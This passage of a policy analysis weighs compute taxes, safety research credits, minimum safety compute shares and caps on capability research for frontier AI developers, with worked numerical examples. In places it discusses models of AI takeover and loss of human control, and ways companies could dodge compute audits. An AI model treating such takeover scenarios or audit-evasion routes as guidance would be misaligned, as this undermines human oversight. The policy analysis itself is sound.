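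The company publishes the results, perhaps every two weeks, with an explanation of its methods, an error estimate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 of its non-capability projects, drawn at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish through a channel where false statements are punishable. They suggest starting with the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and moving to financial filings or direct regulation as soon as possible. A tax return would be another such channel.

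Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Lifland says the auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see went where the company reported and that the company has no hidden compute. A company could pass the first check and still run capability experiments on chips it never listed. Outsiders can verify the split between training and running models now or soon, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), but a safety exemption needs auditors with access to the company's own records.

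In Larsen and Dean's invented example, capability research takes 64 percent of the company's compute, and other research and the safeguard classifiers take 4 percent each. Serving customers takes 19 percent, and 7 percent is idle. The remaining 2 percent serves customers but also supplies training data, so Larsen and Dean add it to capability, for a total of 66 percent. They write that they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

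Even so, the example shows which definitions would matter most for a tax on all of a company's compute. If the company has $100 million of compute and the tax is 20 percent, exempting the non-capability research would save $0.8 million. Exempting the classifiers would save another $0.8 million, so whether monitoring counts as safety research would matter as much as the research exemption itself. Exempting idle chips would save $1.4 million.

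At least one developer already produces rough accounts of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures of its work, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the 6 percent safety figure in the running example, which comes from these accounts, covers only the week of 13 to 20 July. A tax would require figures for the whole year.

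When a developer rents chips, it has the records, but the cloud provider may owe the tax. The provider could charge the developer the tax on all the compute, and the developer could then use its audited accounts to claim a refund for safety compute. In the example, the developer would pay $20 million and get back $1.2 million.

### When one model serves both kinds of research

Even accurate records can't settle how to treat compute that serves both safety and capability research. A developer might train one large base model that its safety researchers study and its capability researchers build on. Each team would need a model even without the other, so the developer can't measure each team's share of the training cost and can only divide it by convention.

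Suppose that the 94 units of capability compute in the running example include 10 for training such a base model. That leaves 84 units for capability experiments and 6 for safety experiments. If k is the fraction of the training cost that the accounts assign to safety, the monthly tax in millions of dollars is:

0.20 × (84 + (1 − k) × 10)

One convention would divide the cost in proportion to use. Safety accounts for 6 of the 90 units of experiments, so k would be 6.7 percent. Another would divide the cost equally between safety and capability, making k 50 percent. The table compares both with assigning the whole cost to capability.

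| Convention | Training cost assigned to safety | Taxable compute | Monthly tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to capability | $0 | $94 million | $18.8 million |
| By use | $0.67 million | $93.3 million | $18.7 million |
| Equal shares | $5 million | $89 million | $17.8 million |

The equal split saves the company $1 million a month compared with assigning everything to capability. That is almost as much as the $1.2 million the company saves from the exemption for its safety experiments, and it requires no extra experiments.

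Dividing the training cost by use costs the government much less, and it gives the company a small reason to do more safety work. Another $1 million of safety experiments would move about $100,000 of the training cost into the exempt account and save about $20,000 in tax. But the company trains the model before anyone knows how researchers will use it, so it would have to pay tax on an estimate and correct the bill later, perhaps several times.

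Joint costs can also span several models. Epoch AI notes that a distilled model depends on compute used to train it, to train the larger "teacher" model and to generate examples with the teacher. Current rules typically count only the first. Some developers also use one model to generate training data for another. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget.

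Suppose a company distils its main model into a small classifier that screens for misuse. If a share of the main model's training counts as safety compute, the company's exemption grows with each new classifier it makes. Erben and colleagues offer guidelines for attributing compute when companies distil or merge models, but they wrote them for compute thresholds. A regulator applying a threshold can count a teacher model's training towards every model that learned from it, because the aim is to estimate how capable each one is. A tax authority that did the same would tax the same chip-hours several times, so it needs a rule that the shares of each training run add up to 100 percent.

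Larsen and Dean's definition gives a simpler convention. Training a base model makes AI more capable, so the whole cost counts as capability, whoever uses the model later. The company's bill is the highest of the three, but this does little harm to safety research. The company would train the model anyway, so taxing the whole run doesn't raise the price of the next safety experiment, which still costs 1.00 per unit. Splitting the training cost between capability and safety would mainly lower the tax on that run.

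The convention also needs a rule for models that change purpose. If a company trains a full-size model on filtered data as a safety experiment, the run might qualify for an exemption. But if the model works well, the company may decide to release it, and the government could then collect the tax on the training run. This wouldn't penalise the company for choosing the safer model, because it would have owed the same tax on an ordinary model of the same size.

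## The case for paying for safety research out of the tax

Exempting safety research from the tax saves the hypothetical developer only $1.2 million a month. The uniform 20 percent tax brings in up to $20 million, more than three times the $6 million the developer spends on safety compute. A government could do far more for safety research by taxing every chip-hour and spending the revenue on that research.

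A government could put the revenue into a fund that makes safety research grants, or use it to rent chips and give researchers free hours on them. It could also offer a tax credit that lets a company subtract part of its spending on safety research from its tax bill.

In practice the developer would probably buy less compute once it cost more. The table assumes that the developer keeps spending $100 million a month, tax included, and that the government buys compute at the untaxed price of $1.00 a unit.

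| Policy | Safety compute (million units) | Capability compute (million units) | Revenue left for other purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 6.0 | 94.0 | $0 |
| Uniform tax, revenue spent elsewhere | 5.0 | 78.3 | $16.7 million |
| Safety exemption | 6.0 | 78.3 | $15.7 million |
| Uniform tax, revenue spent on safety compute | 21.7 | 78.3 | $0 |

Spending the revenue on chips also lets the tax reduce capability research during a shortage. When the number of chips is fixed, owners absorb a plain tax by cutting rents, and the developer keeps using all its compute. But if the government spends the proceeds on compute, its purchases replace the ones the developer drops, so rents stay at $1.00 and almost 16 million units move out of capability research.

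In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, with the same invented values as before, this shift would roughly double the odds of avoiding a disaster. For example, a developer's 2.9 percent chance of causing one would fall to about 1.5 percent, whereas the uniform tax alone barely changed it. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that a chip-hour is as useful in a university as inside the company, where researchers can study unreleased models, and that the developer doesn't cut its own safety work in response.

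### How a credit compares with an exemption

A credit can do exactly what an exemption does. Suppose compute costs p before tax and the tax rate is t, so the developer pays p(1 + t). A credit then returns a share c of that payment. The credit restores the untaxed price if:

p(1 + t)(1 − c) = p

Solving for c gives:

c = t/(1 + t)

With a 20 percent tax, the credit rate c is 0.2/1.2, or 16.7 percent. The developer pays $7.2 million for its 6 million units of safety compute and gets $1.2 million back. The credit rate is lower than the tax rate only because it applies to a price that already includes the tax. Tax officials would need the same records and the same definition of safety research for either policy.

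A credit can lower the price of safety compute by more than an exemption, which only removes the tax. A 25 percent credit would bring the price down to $0.90, below its price without any tax. With an exemption alone, raising safety's share of this developer's compute from 6 to 25 percent took a tax of about 130 percent, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 2. A 20 percent tax with a credit of about 56 percent would reach the same share. If total compute stayed at 100 million units, the credit would cost $16.9 million a month, less than the $20 million the tax would raise. At an elasticity of 1, the credit would have to be about 81 percent, and the tax would have to rise to 25 percent to pay for it.

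A larger credit also gives developers a stronger incentive to pass off capability compute as safety work. Doing so saves a developer $0.20 per unit under the exemption and about $0.67 under the 56 percent credit.

### Taxing everything and refunding the clean use

Economists developed this combination of a tax and a subsidy to deal with pollution. A deposit on a drinks can is a tax on the purchase, and the buyer gets it back by returning the can. Nobody has to catch people littering, because anyone who litters has already paid. *The Case for a Two-Part Instrument* (Fullerton and Wolverton, 1997) extends the idea to other kinds of waste. The government imposes a presumptive tax, which treats all production as dirty, then subsidizes producers only to the extent that they use cleaner methods.

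Fullerton and Wolverton (2000), in *Two Generalizations of a Deposit-Refund System*, show that such a pair can produce exactly the same result as a direct tax on pollution that officials can't observe. In their model, firms make a product from a clean input and a dirty one. Let H be the harm that one more unit of the dirty input does to everybody else, and let q_d and q_c be the extra output from one more unit of the dirty and the clean input. The right rates are:

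tax on each unit of output = H/q_d

subsidy on each unit of clean input = H · q_c/q_d

A direct tax on pollution has two effects. It makes the dirty input more expensive relative to the clean one, so firms pollute less per unit of output, and it raises the price of the product, so people buy less. The subsidy has the first effect and the tax on output has the second.

In the AI case, total compute is the output, and safety and capability compute are the clean and dirty inputs. Each unit of either adds one unit to the total, so q_c and q_d both equal 1. If a unit of capability compute does $0.20 of expected harm, the government should tax every unit of compute by $0.20 and return $0.20 for each unit of safety compute. It collects $20 million from the developer, returns $1.2 million and keeps $18.8 million, the same amount a direct tax on capability compute would raise.

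The scheme is attractive because it puts the burden of proof on developers. If only capability research were taxed, officials would have to show that a particular job was capability research, and a developer could gain by keeping vague records. Under a presumptive tax, developers pay the full rate on any job they don't document. Officials still have to count the chips and judge refund claims, but they only have to examine the compute those claims cover. Faivre and Cen suggest spending AI tax revenue on oversight capacity, which could include auditors to check the claims.

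The subsidy can go to someone other than the taxpayer, which suits universities that rent chips on which somebody else has paid the tax.

Fullerton and Wolverton list several weaknesses, and most carry over to compute. Policymakers may struggle to identify every clean activity that deserves the subsidy. A generous payment may tempt people to steal waste and claim for it. If one industry causes several kinds of harm, the government has to tax everything at the rate for the worst and give partial refunds for the rest. By that logic, an experiment that advances both safety and capability would get back only part of the tax. The government also has to collect the deposit on imports, and a developer that rented chips abroad for its capability research would escape a purely domestic tax.

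The theory also justifies a refund only up to the amount of the tax. A larger subsidy needs a different argument, and Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives one: safety research benefits the public, but the company that pays for it doesn't capture most of that benefit. If each unit of safety compute did outsiders $0.30 of good, the right payment would be $0.50. Neither argument implies that the government should spend exactly what the tax raises. The right amount depends on what the research achieves and could be more or less than the revenue.

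### Credits without a tax

Haykel works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that proposed a 25 percent tax credit for AI security research and responsible development in March 2025. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group wanted Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget reconciliation package. Under the group's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a company would have to publish its findings, maintain a public safety policy and spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before. The credit would expire after ten years. Its eight eligible areas include alignment and interpretability but also data privacy, bias and collaboration between people and AI, so a company could earn it without working on catastrophic risk.

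Haykel gives the example of a developer with $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying research. Haykel describes 25 percent of the research spending, or $10 million, as the part of the developer's income that becomes tax-exempt. A normal tax credit of $10 million would cut the tax bill by $10 million, but exempting $10 million of income from the 21 percent US corporate tax cuts it by only $2.1 million, about 5 percent of the research spending.

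The rule about spending more than last year is meant to stop the government from paying for research that companies would have done anyway, but it works badly in an industry growing this fast. A developer whose compute grew fourfold in a year, as Anthropic's did, could cut safety from 6 percent of its compute to just over 1.5 percent and still use more compute for safety than the year before. A rule based on safety's share of compute would be harder to satisfy through growth alone.

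*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, *SMU Law Review*, 2026) proposes a credit for safety research, tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a way to take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend them on public safety work. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel want to make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, because they think American policymakers will reject anything that seems to handicap American companies. A 2025 draft also proposed tax surcharges on companies that took preventable safety risks, according to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed it.

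The model for a safety credit is the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that those companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed how they spent the next dollar. A safety credit would likewise influence a research director's decision about who gets the next cluster of GPUs. Regulators approved hundreds of orphan drugs in the following decades. Each drug needed that approval before it could be sold, and Narotzki points out that safety research has no such clear endpoint. The draft's answer was to start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, and to refine them later.

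Arbel also replies to the objection that companies would claim the credit for capability work. Arbel argues that companies already have such strong reasons to invest in capability that elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational, especially given the damage to their reputations. But if those reasons are that strong, a modest subsidy won't move many chips to safety research either, and a subsidy large enough to do so would also be large enough to make false claims worthwhile.

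Neither proposal taxes capability compute, so they share a problem that Fullerton and Wolverton identify in subsidies for pollution control. On its own, such a subsidy makes the polluting product cheaper, and people buy more of it. A 25 percent credit on $6 million a month of safety compute would give the developer $1.5 million, which it could spend on capability research. Fullerton and Wolverton accept that a government can pay for the subsidy with a slightly higher income tax, but where a single industry does the harm, they would tax that industry. In the race model, too, Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can often make the race more dangerous, though subsidising one that is much more safety-conscious often helps.

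A credit against income tax is also useless to a company with no taxable profit, unless it can carry the credit forward to a profitable year. Haykel suggests that loss-making developers could receive the credit as a cash refund or sell it to another company. Applying the credit to a compute tax instead would solve most of the problem, because every developer that uses chips owes that tax even if it makes no profit. The hypothetical developer could subtract its $1.2 million from a bill of $20 million. With a 16.7 percent credit, a non-profit that used its chips only for safety research would owe nothing. It would need a cash refund to benefit from a larger credit.

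### How much money the research could use

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, bases the case for spending on the value of the lives at stake. Americans' willingness to pay to avoid small risks of death implies that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the scenarios Jones tested, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified, even if future generations were given no weight. The result depends on how much risk the spending removes, which nobody knows. Gan notes that Jones asks on the last page whether a tax on GPUs should pay for safety research, but Jones doesn't answer the question.

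Jones's figure of 1 percent of GDP is roughly $300 billion for the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, so a 20 percent tax on all of it would raise around $8 billion a year. Taxing several developers of that size would still raise much less than Jones's figure, although safety researchers would have trouble spending $8 billion sensibly at first.

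Public grants for safety research are far smaller than the revenue the tax could raise. The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, is an international fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. It launched with £15 million, or about $20 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) put the total at £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. A 20 percent tax on Anthropic's compute for a single quarter would be more than fifty times as large as the fund.

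Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can also get computing time from Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The technology news site DIGIT reported at the launch that the offer included up to £5 million in cloud credits. That is about $6.7 million, little more than the hypothetical developer spends on safety compute in a month.

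Many more researchers apply for safety research funding than receive it. The UK AI Security Institute received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and chose 60 projects. These figures don't show how good the rejected projects were, but they suggest there is demand for a larger fund. Using free compute also requires skilled staff, so a fund that bought only chips would soon run short of people.

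### Whether earmarked money adds to the total

A law that reserves revenue for one purpose doesn't stop the legislature from cutting what it already spends on that purpose. American state lotteries offer a good test, because some states reserve the profits for schools and others put them in the general budget. *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures* (Evans and Zhang 2007) compares the two groups and finds that 50 to 70 cents of each reserved dollar reached local school districts. Where the profits went into the general budget, state funding for schools rose by about 30 cents for each dollar of profit.

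Earmarking therefore helped, but legislatures moved some of the money elsewhere. At the same rates, $20 million of earmarked compute tax would add $10 million to $14 million to safety research, while $20 million of general revenue would add about $6 million. Another lottery study, *Does Earmarking Matter?*, found a similar gap, with an earmarked dollar raising education spending by about 36 cents more than a non-earmarked one. But Crowley and Hoffer, who studied earmarking in general in *Dedicating Tax Revenue*, concluded that it does little to raise total spending on the chosen purpose, though it does raise government spending on other things.

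Earmarking can also change how money is divided within the chosen purpose. Bell, Wehde and Wiens-Strucky (2020), in *Supplement or Supplant?*, found that lottery earmarks were associated with a 5 percent rise in state funding for higher education. Merit-based student aid rose by 135 percent, while need-based aid fell by about 12 percent. A safety fund could likewise grow while giving more money to popular topics and less to neglected ones.

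Governments spend so little on AI safety research that they would have almost nothing to withdraw when the tax money arrived. School lotteries are different because states spend far more on education than the lotteries bring in, which leaves legislatures plenty of school money to withdraw. For safety research, the bigger risk is that private developers cut their own spending. If the hypothetical developer decided that the public programme had safety covered and put its whole budget into capability work, total safety compute would be 16.7 million units, all paid for by the tax. That is still nearly three times the original 6 million, but the developer's own safety teams would have lost their chips.

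How much a credit displaces a developer's own safety spending depends on the elasticity of substitution between safety and capability research. At an elasticity of 1, the developer spends as much of its own money on safety as before, and the whole credit goes to extra safety compute. Below 1, the developer spends less of its own money on safety as safety compute gets cheaper, so part of the credit ends up funding capability research.

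Congress would also have to agree to spend the money on safety research, and the current bills assign it to other uses. But Leddy reports that Senator Wyden's staff invited suggestions on how to spend the proceeds of the data-centre tax.

### Revenue that falls when the tax works

A compute tax raises less money if it discourages compute use. If the developer holds its spending at $100 million including the tax, a 20 percent tax raises $16.7 million, instead of the $20 million it would raise if purchases didn't change. If each 1 percent rise in price cuts the developer's purchases by about 2 percent, the tax raises $13.9 million. In that case revenue peaks at $25 million, at a tax rate of 100 percent, and a 200 percent tax raises only $22.2 million. A government that wants to slow AI sharply would therefore choose rates so high that the safety fund shrinks.

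While compute spending is growing several-fold a year, a moderate tax would probably raise more money every year anyway. A pause in frontier development would be harder to handle, because revenue from research compute would collapse just when safety researchers had time to catch up. Researchers funded by the tax would also have a financial reason to hope that it didn't slow AI very much.

In Gan's model of a single developer approaching superhuman AI, safety compute does the most good early, because knowledge gained then protects against more of the danger still to come. But compute grows throughout, so most of the tax revenue would arrive late, even without a pause. A government could borrow against the later revenue, or start the fund with money from general taxation and repay it later.

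Gan also compares taking safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research, which bears on whom to tax. If customers can use capability research's chips as soon as that research no longer needs them, they lose more from a delay than from giving up some compute now, so taking the compute from them does less harm. In the main scenario, doing so early cuts the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75 percent to 51 percent, within a percentage point of the result of the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research. On that reasoning, even a tax on tokens sold to customers, which does little to slow development, could make AI safer if it paid for safety research.

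The answer changes when research takes a larger share of the chips, because a given cut then causes less delay. Capability research takes 50 percent of compute in the scenario, and above about 64 percent it becomes the better source of the money. Gan cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. For a company like that, raising the money from research compute is better in the model.

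## The case for minimum compute shares instead of a tax

A tax raises the price of compute and leaves each developer to decide how much safety research to do at the new price. A safety floor requires developers to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research, whatever chips cost.

The difference is clearest in a chip shortage, when a 20 percent tax may only take some of the hypothetical developer's profit, while a floor would immediately change how it uses its chips. If the government required 25 percent of research compute to go to safety, the developer would have to raise safety research from 6 million to 25 million of its 100 million units a month and cut capability research from 94 million to 75 million. If chip prices then doubled and its budget stayed the same, it could buy only half as many units, but it would still have to use at least 25 percent of them for safety.

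### What a floor fixes and what it leaves open

The tax rate that would raise safety to 25 percent of compute depends on how readily developers substitute safety research for capability research. No government knows that in advance, so it would have to pick a rate, wait and adjust. Requiring developers to spend at least 25 percent of their compute on safety reaches that share without an estimate of how readily they substitute.

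In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, a uniform tax could make things better or worse depending on θ, which measures how much harder safety gets as performance improves. The effect of a minimum safety share depends less on θ. With α and β at 0.5, raising every developer's safety share from 6 to 25 percent of its compute multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 2.2 if θ is 0.5 and by 2.4 if θ is 1.5. A developer's 2.9 percent chance of causing one would fall to between 1.2 and 1.4 percent. Since all the developers move together, none loses ground in the race. The calculation assumes that the extra safety compute is as useful as the first 6 percent. A company that sees no value in the work could meet its quota with large, uninformative experiments, because the rule would set only the amount of compute.

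The cost of a floor is also uncertain, and the government would not see it. A 20 percent tax costs this developer at most $20 million a month. If the 19 million units it has to move were each worth $1.50 in capability work and nothing in extra safety work, the floor would cost it $28.5 million. If the developer already had some interest in doing the research, the cost would be much lower.

A floor does put an indirect price on capability research. Under a 25 percent floor, every three units of capability compute require one unit of safety compute, so a company that thinks the extra safety work is worthless pays 1.33 for each unit of capability. In general, with a floor of f, the cost is:

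1/(1 − f)

This makes a floor similar to a tax whose revenue buys safety compute. A floor of 21.7 percent would produce the same split as a 20 percent tax spent that way. With a floor, no legislature could spend the money on something else, and the chips would go to the company's own researchers, who can study unreleased models. But the government would raise no revenue, and the company would choose the projects.

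Minimum compute shares burden companies that already do a lot of safety research less than uniform taxes do. A developer above the minimum owes nothing and doesn't have to change anything, whereas a uniform tax charges it for every safety experiment. The Institute for Progress judges policies on automated AI research partly by whether they systematically disadvantage more cautious companies.

But a minimum share for safety research limits only the fraction of compute that goes to capability research, not the amount. If the developer's compute doubled every six months, its capability compute would be back at 94 million units about two months after the floor took effect. Slowing capability research for longer would require a much higher floor or a second one.

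### Seventy percent for customers, 25 for safety

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed requiring companies to devote minimum shares of their total compute to serving outside customers and to safety research. For example, minimums of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. The customer minimum lets companies keep earning money from their existing models. Raising it to 100 percent would effectively pause AI development, since companies would have no chips left for training.

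The customer floor needs its own rules because a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with its models and then buy the data back, or train on its customers' conversations. The project would have companies agree to do neither and give auditors enough access to check that customer traffic is genuine. The floors also need a rule for idle chips. Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company has 7 percent of its compute idle, so if idle chips counted in the total, it couldn't meet both floors even with no capability research.

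The safety floor would start at about 5 percent, a figure chosen so that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capability work. Auditors and companies would then adjust the rules until the compute produced safety progress without much capability progress, and only then raise the floor to something like 25 percent. The project recommends pilots of 5 to 20 percent now. Its authors are confident that the strict version would be good once AI can fully automate software engineering, which they expect between 2027 and 2030, but they disagree about whether it would be good today.

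They prefer shares to more flexible rules partly because a government can't easily use a share to punish a company it dislikes. A share applies to every frontier company alike, while a rule that depends on somebody's judgment of risk could be used against one of them. They also admit that holding capability research to a constant share has a serious drawback, because it adds most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak. They would rather have that time later, when the dangers are greater and the systems can help with safety research. They think a good version of a limit on each company's risk would do better, but would take longer to prepare and be easier to get wrong.

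### Publish what the safety compute produces

A safety floor would be useless if companies could fill it with capability research. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so it would have the regulator check whether the company has published the work, which is easier. By default, companies would have to publish the results and code from everything they run on safety compute, apart from exceptions approved in advance. Researchers could ask an outside auditor to let them withhold more. The auditor would see the full records and make sure that any capability advance was published.

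A company would then have little reason to use its safety compute to look for a better training method, because its competitors would get the method too. In the race model, an advance that helps everybody equally doesn't improve anyone's chance of winning.

The incentive is weaker than that suggests, for two reasons. First, the floor requires the company to spend the compute anyway, so the chips cost it nothing extra, and a published advance that improves all AI products may still be worth more to it than a published safety result. Second, the company can gain more than its rivals from the same paper if it has more chips to apply the method or has already been using it for weeks. A short publication deadline would reduce that head start.

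The larger harm is to safety research. Much of the most relevant work uses a company's newest model and production code, and a company that had to publish everything might keep both out of its safety experiments. Researchers would then study older or simpler systems, and their findings might not carry over. Published interpretability work on a new architecture could reveal the architecture. Publishing a working red-teaming method for getting dangerous instructions out of a model would help the people the research is meant to stop. Stricter publication rules would make the minimum share easier to enforce but the research less useful, and the authors say they are unsure how to balance the two.

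They consider one alternative competitive with their own. Companies could keep the work private, and auditors would check that it was safety research and estimate how much each company would gain from using the findings in its main models. The government would adjust the minimum share more when the work produced more capability. This would protect secret methods but require the judgments that the publication rule avoids.

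### A cap on capability research

In November 2026, Larsen and Dean proposed limiting capability research directly. Under a 15 percent cap, a company could use the other 85 percent of its compute for anything else. Suppose the hypothetical developer spends another $100 million a month on serving customers, for a total of $200 million. The table shows its monthly spending under each rule, in millions of dollars. It assumes that the extra compute for the 5 percent floor comes from capability research, and that all the compute freed by the cap goes to customers.

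| Rule | Customers | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6 | 94 |
| 5 percent safety floor | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 70 percent customer floor and 25 percent safety floor | 140 | 50 | 10 |
| 15 percent cap on capability research | 164 | 6 | 30 |

The last row is the worst case for safety research, since a cap doesn't guarantee it any compute. In Larsen and Dean's own, more generous illustration, capability work falls from 66 to 20 percent of the company's compute, and other research rises from 4 to 11 percent. Customers still get about 30 of the 46 percentage points freed.

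Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems improve themselves very quickly, by a year. Under Gan's square-root formula for the pace of research, cutting research from 66 to 15 percent of compute would cause a similar delay, stretching an 18-month period to about 27 months. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to put a more durable policy in place.

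Under a deployment lag, a company could also be limited to using models that were some months old for its own AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate the cap as about as good as the lag or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag does more in the long run. All of these rules depend on the audited compute accounts that Lifland wants companies to publish.

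*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a milder minimum that would take effect only when models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The 25 percent figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. That is a fair guide to what a dangerous industry can afford, but it doesn't show how much AI safety research would be useful.

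### Who should give up the chips

Safety research can get extra compute from capability research or from customers. The AI Futures Project would take all of it from capability research and also give customers more compute. Gan's model compares how much each source reduces danger per unit of service that customers lose.

The model follows one developer from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats the best human experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months. The baseline gives capability research 50 percent of compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent, and it puts the chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control, at 75 percent. At any moment, the danger (Gan calls it the hazard) is:

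hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger per month of using models at the current level, and k is the danger of each further step in capability. Speed is how fast capability is advancing, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves all future danger. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

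Taking compute from capability research delays all capability advances, while taking it from customers leaves their dates unchanged. The delay has two effects on the hazard. The developer spends more months at each dangerous level, so h applies for longer, but safety researchers have more time to build up S before the next level arrives. In the baseline the second effect is larger, and taking a unit of compute from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than taking one from customers.

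Delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips capability research no longer needs. The wait for chips matters more the more of them customers can use, which is the reason for Gan's threshold. If customers would have more than 63.5 percent of compute after the finish, it is better to take the extra safety compute from them now. Below that, capability research should give some up too. In the main scenario customers end up with 95 percent, so the extra safety compute comes from them. If they could never use more than 45 percent, the best constant split would cut capability research's share to about 41 percent.

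Gan lets customers lose up to 11.5 percent of the service they would have had over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. A constant split within that limit gives safety 14.8 percent of compute and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. The chance falls to 51 percent if safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and drops to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Going from 75 to 51 percent cuts the total hazard, H, roughly in half, and the same schedule would lower a 25 percent chance of catastrophe to 14 percent.

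These results depend on the scenario's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would bring the risk down to 40 percent. The calculation also assumes that the danger ends when the developer reaches the endpoint. In a test where the danger continued, one of Gan's constant splits left the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent.

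The model's main answer conflicts with the AI Futures Project's floors. A 70 percent customer floor would forbid it, because it takes chips from customers, who start with only 45 percent. Much of the disagreement is about how much service customers should have to lose. If Gan's limit is six times higher, the best plan that takes compute only from customers leaves a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 21 percent for the best plan that also slows capability research.

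The timing also differs, since the project's safety floor starts low and rises while Gan's safety share starts high and falls. Starting low gives the project's auditors time to learn the job. There is also a deeper disagreement about whether safety work on today's models will still help with much stronger ones. Gan's baseline assumes that this work keeps all its value. For safety's share to rise relative to customers', a month of safety work would have to become more than three times as productive over the period. People who expect AI systems to do most of the safety research may find that easy to believe.

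### What became of earlier promises

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind. In 2023 it set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and committed 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received that compute. According to Quartz's summary of the report, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. In May 2024, after both team leaders had resigned, OpenAI dissolved the team into its wider research (Goldman, 2024). A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. These accounts rely heavily on unnamed insiders, but they agree that the team got far less than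 the promise implied.

The wording was also weak, because 20 percent of the compute secured by mid-2023 is a fixed amount, while a company's total keeps growing. If the total grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute spending has, that amount would be 5 percent of the company's compute after one year and just over 1 percent after two. A floor avoids this only if the law defines it as a share of current compute.

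Gan cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for a larger share, at least a third of AI research and development budgets, to go to safety and ethical use. This category is broader than safety research, and budgets include salaries, but a third of the hypothetical developer's compute would be $33 million a month instead of $6 million. Governments haven't required a specific amount either. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models and accept independent audits, but Gan notes that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety.

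### Putting a price on falling short

OpenAI paid no penalty for missing its target. A law could penalize companies by charging them for each unit they fall below the floor, which would combine a floor with a tax. With a 25 percent floor on research compute, the hypothetical developer is 19 million units short. At $0.50 a unit, it would owe $9.5 million a month if it changed nothing. It would do more safety research wherever that cost less than $0.50 a unit and pay the charge on the rest of the shortfall, so the government would know the rule's maximum cost. At $1.00 a unit, the charge would raise enough to buy the missing compute for researchers elsewhere.

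A government could also combine a uniform tax with a floor on the share of compute that goes to safety research. If the developer held its spending at $100 million, a 20 percent tax would leave it with 83.3 million units, and a 25 percent floor would reserve 20.8 million of them for safety. Capability compute would fall to 62.5 million, compared with 75 million under the floor alone and 78.3 million under the tax alone. The tax would bring in $16.7 million a month, and the company couldn't cut safety research below the floor to pay it.

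## How much compute safety research uses

The hypothetical developer's 6 percent safety share comes from one week at one company. If the usual share is nearer 2 percent, an exemption would save developers very little and a 25 percent floor would be a drastic change. If it is nearer 15 percent, taxing safety research is a bigger mistake and the floor is easier to reach.

### One week at Anthropic

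Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute for safety work from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to an account it published on 17 September. *AI正自主制造下一代AI？* (胡, 2026), a Chinese news report on the release, says the company counted all its compute for that week and sorted the jobs by type. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as saying it tracks compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

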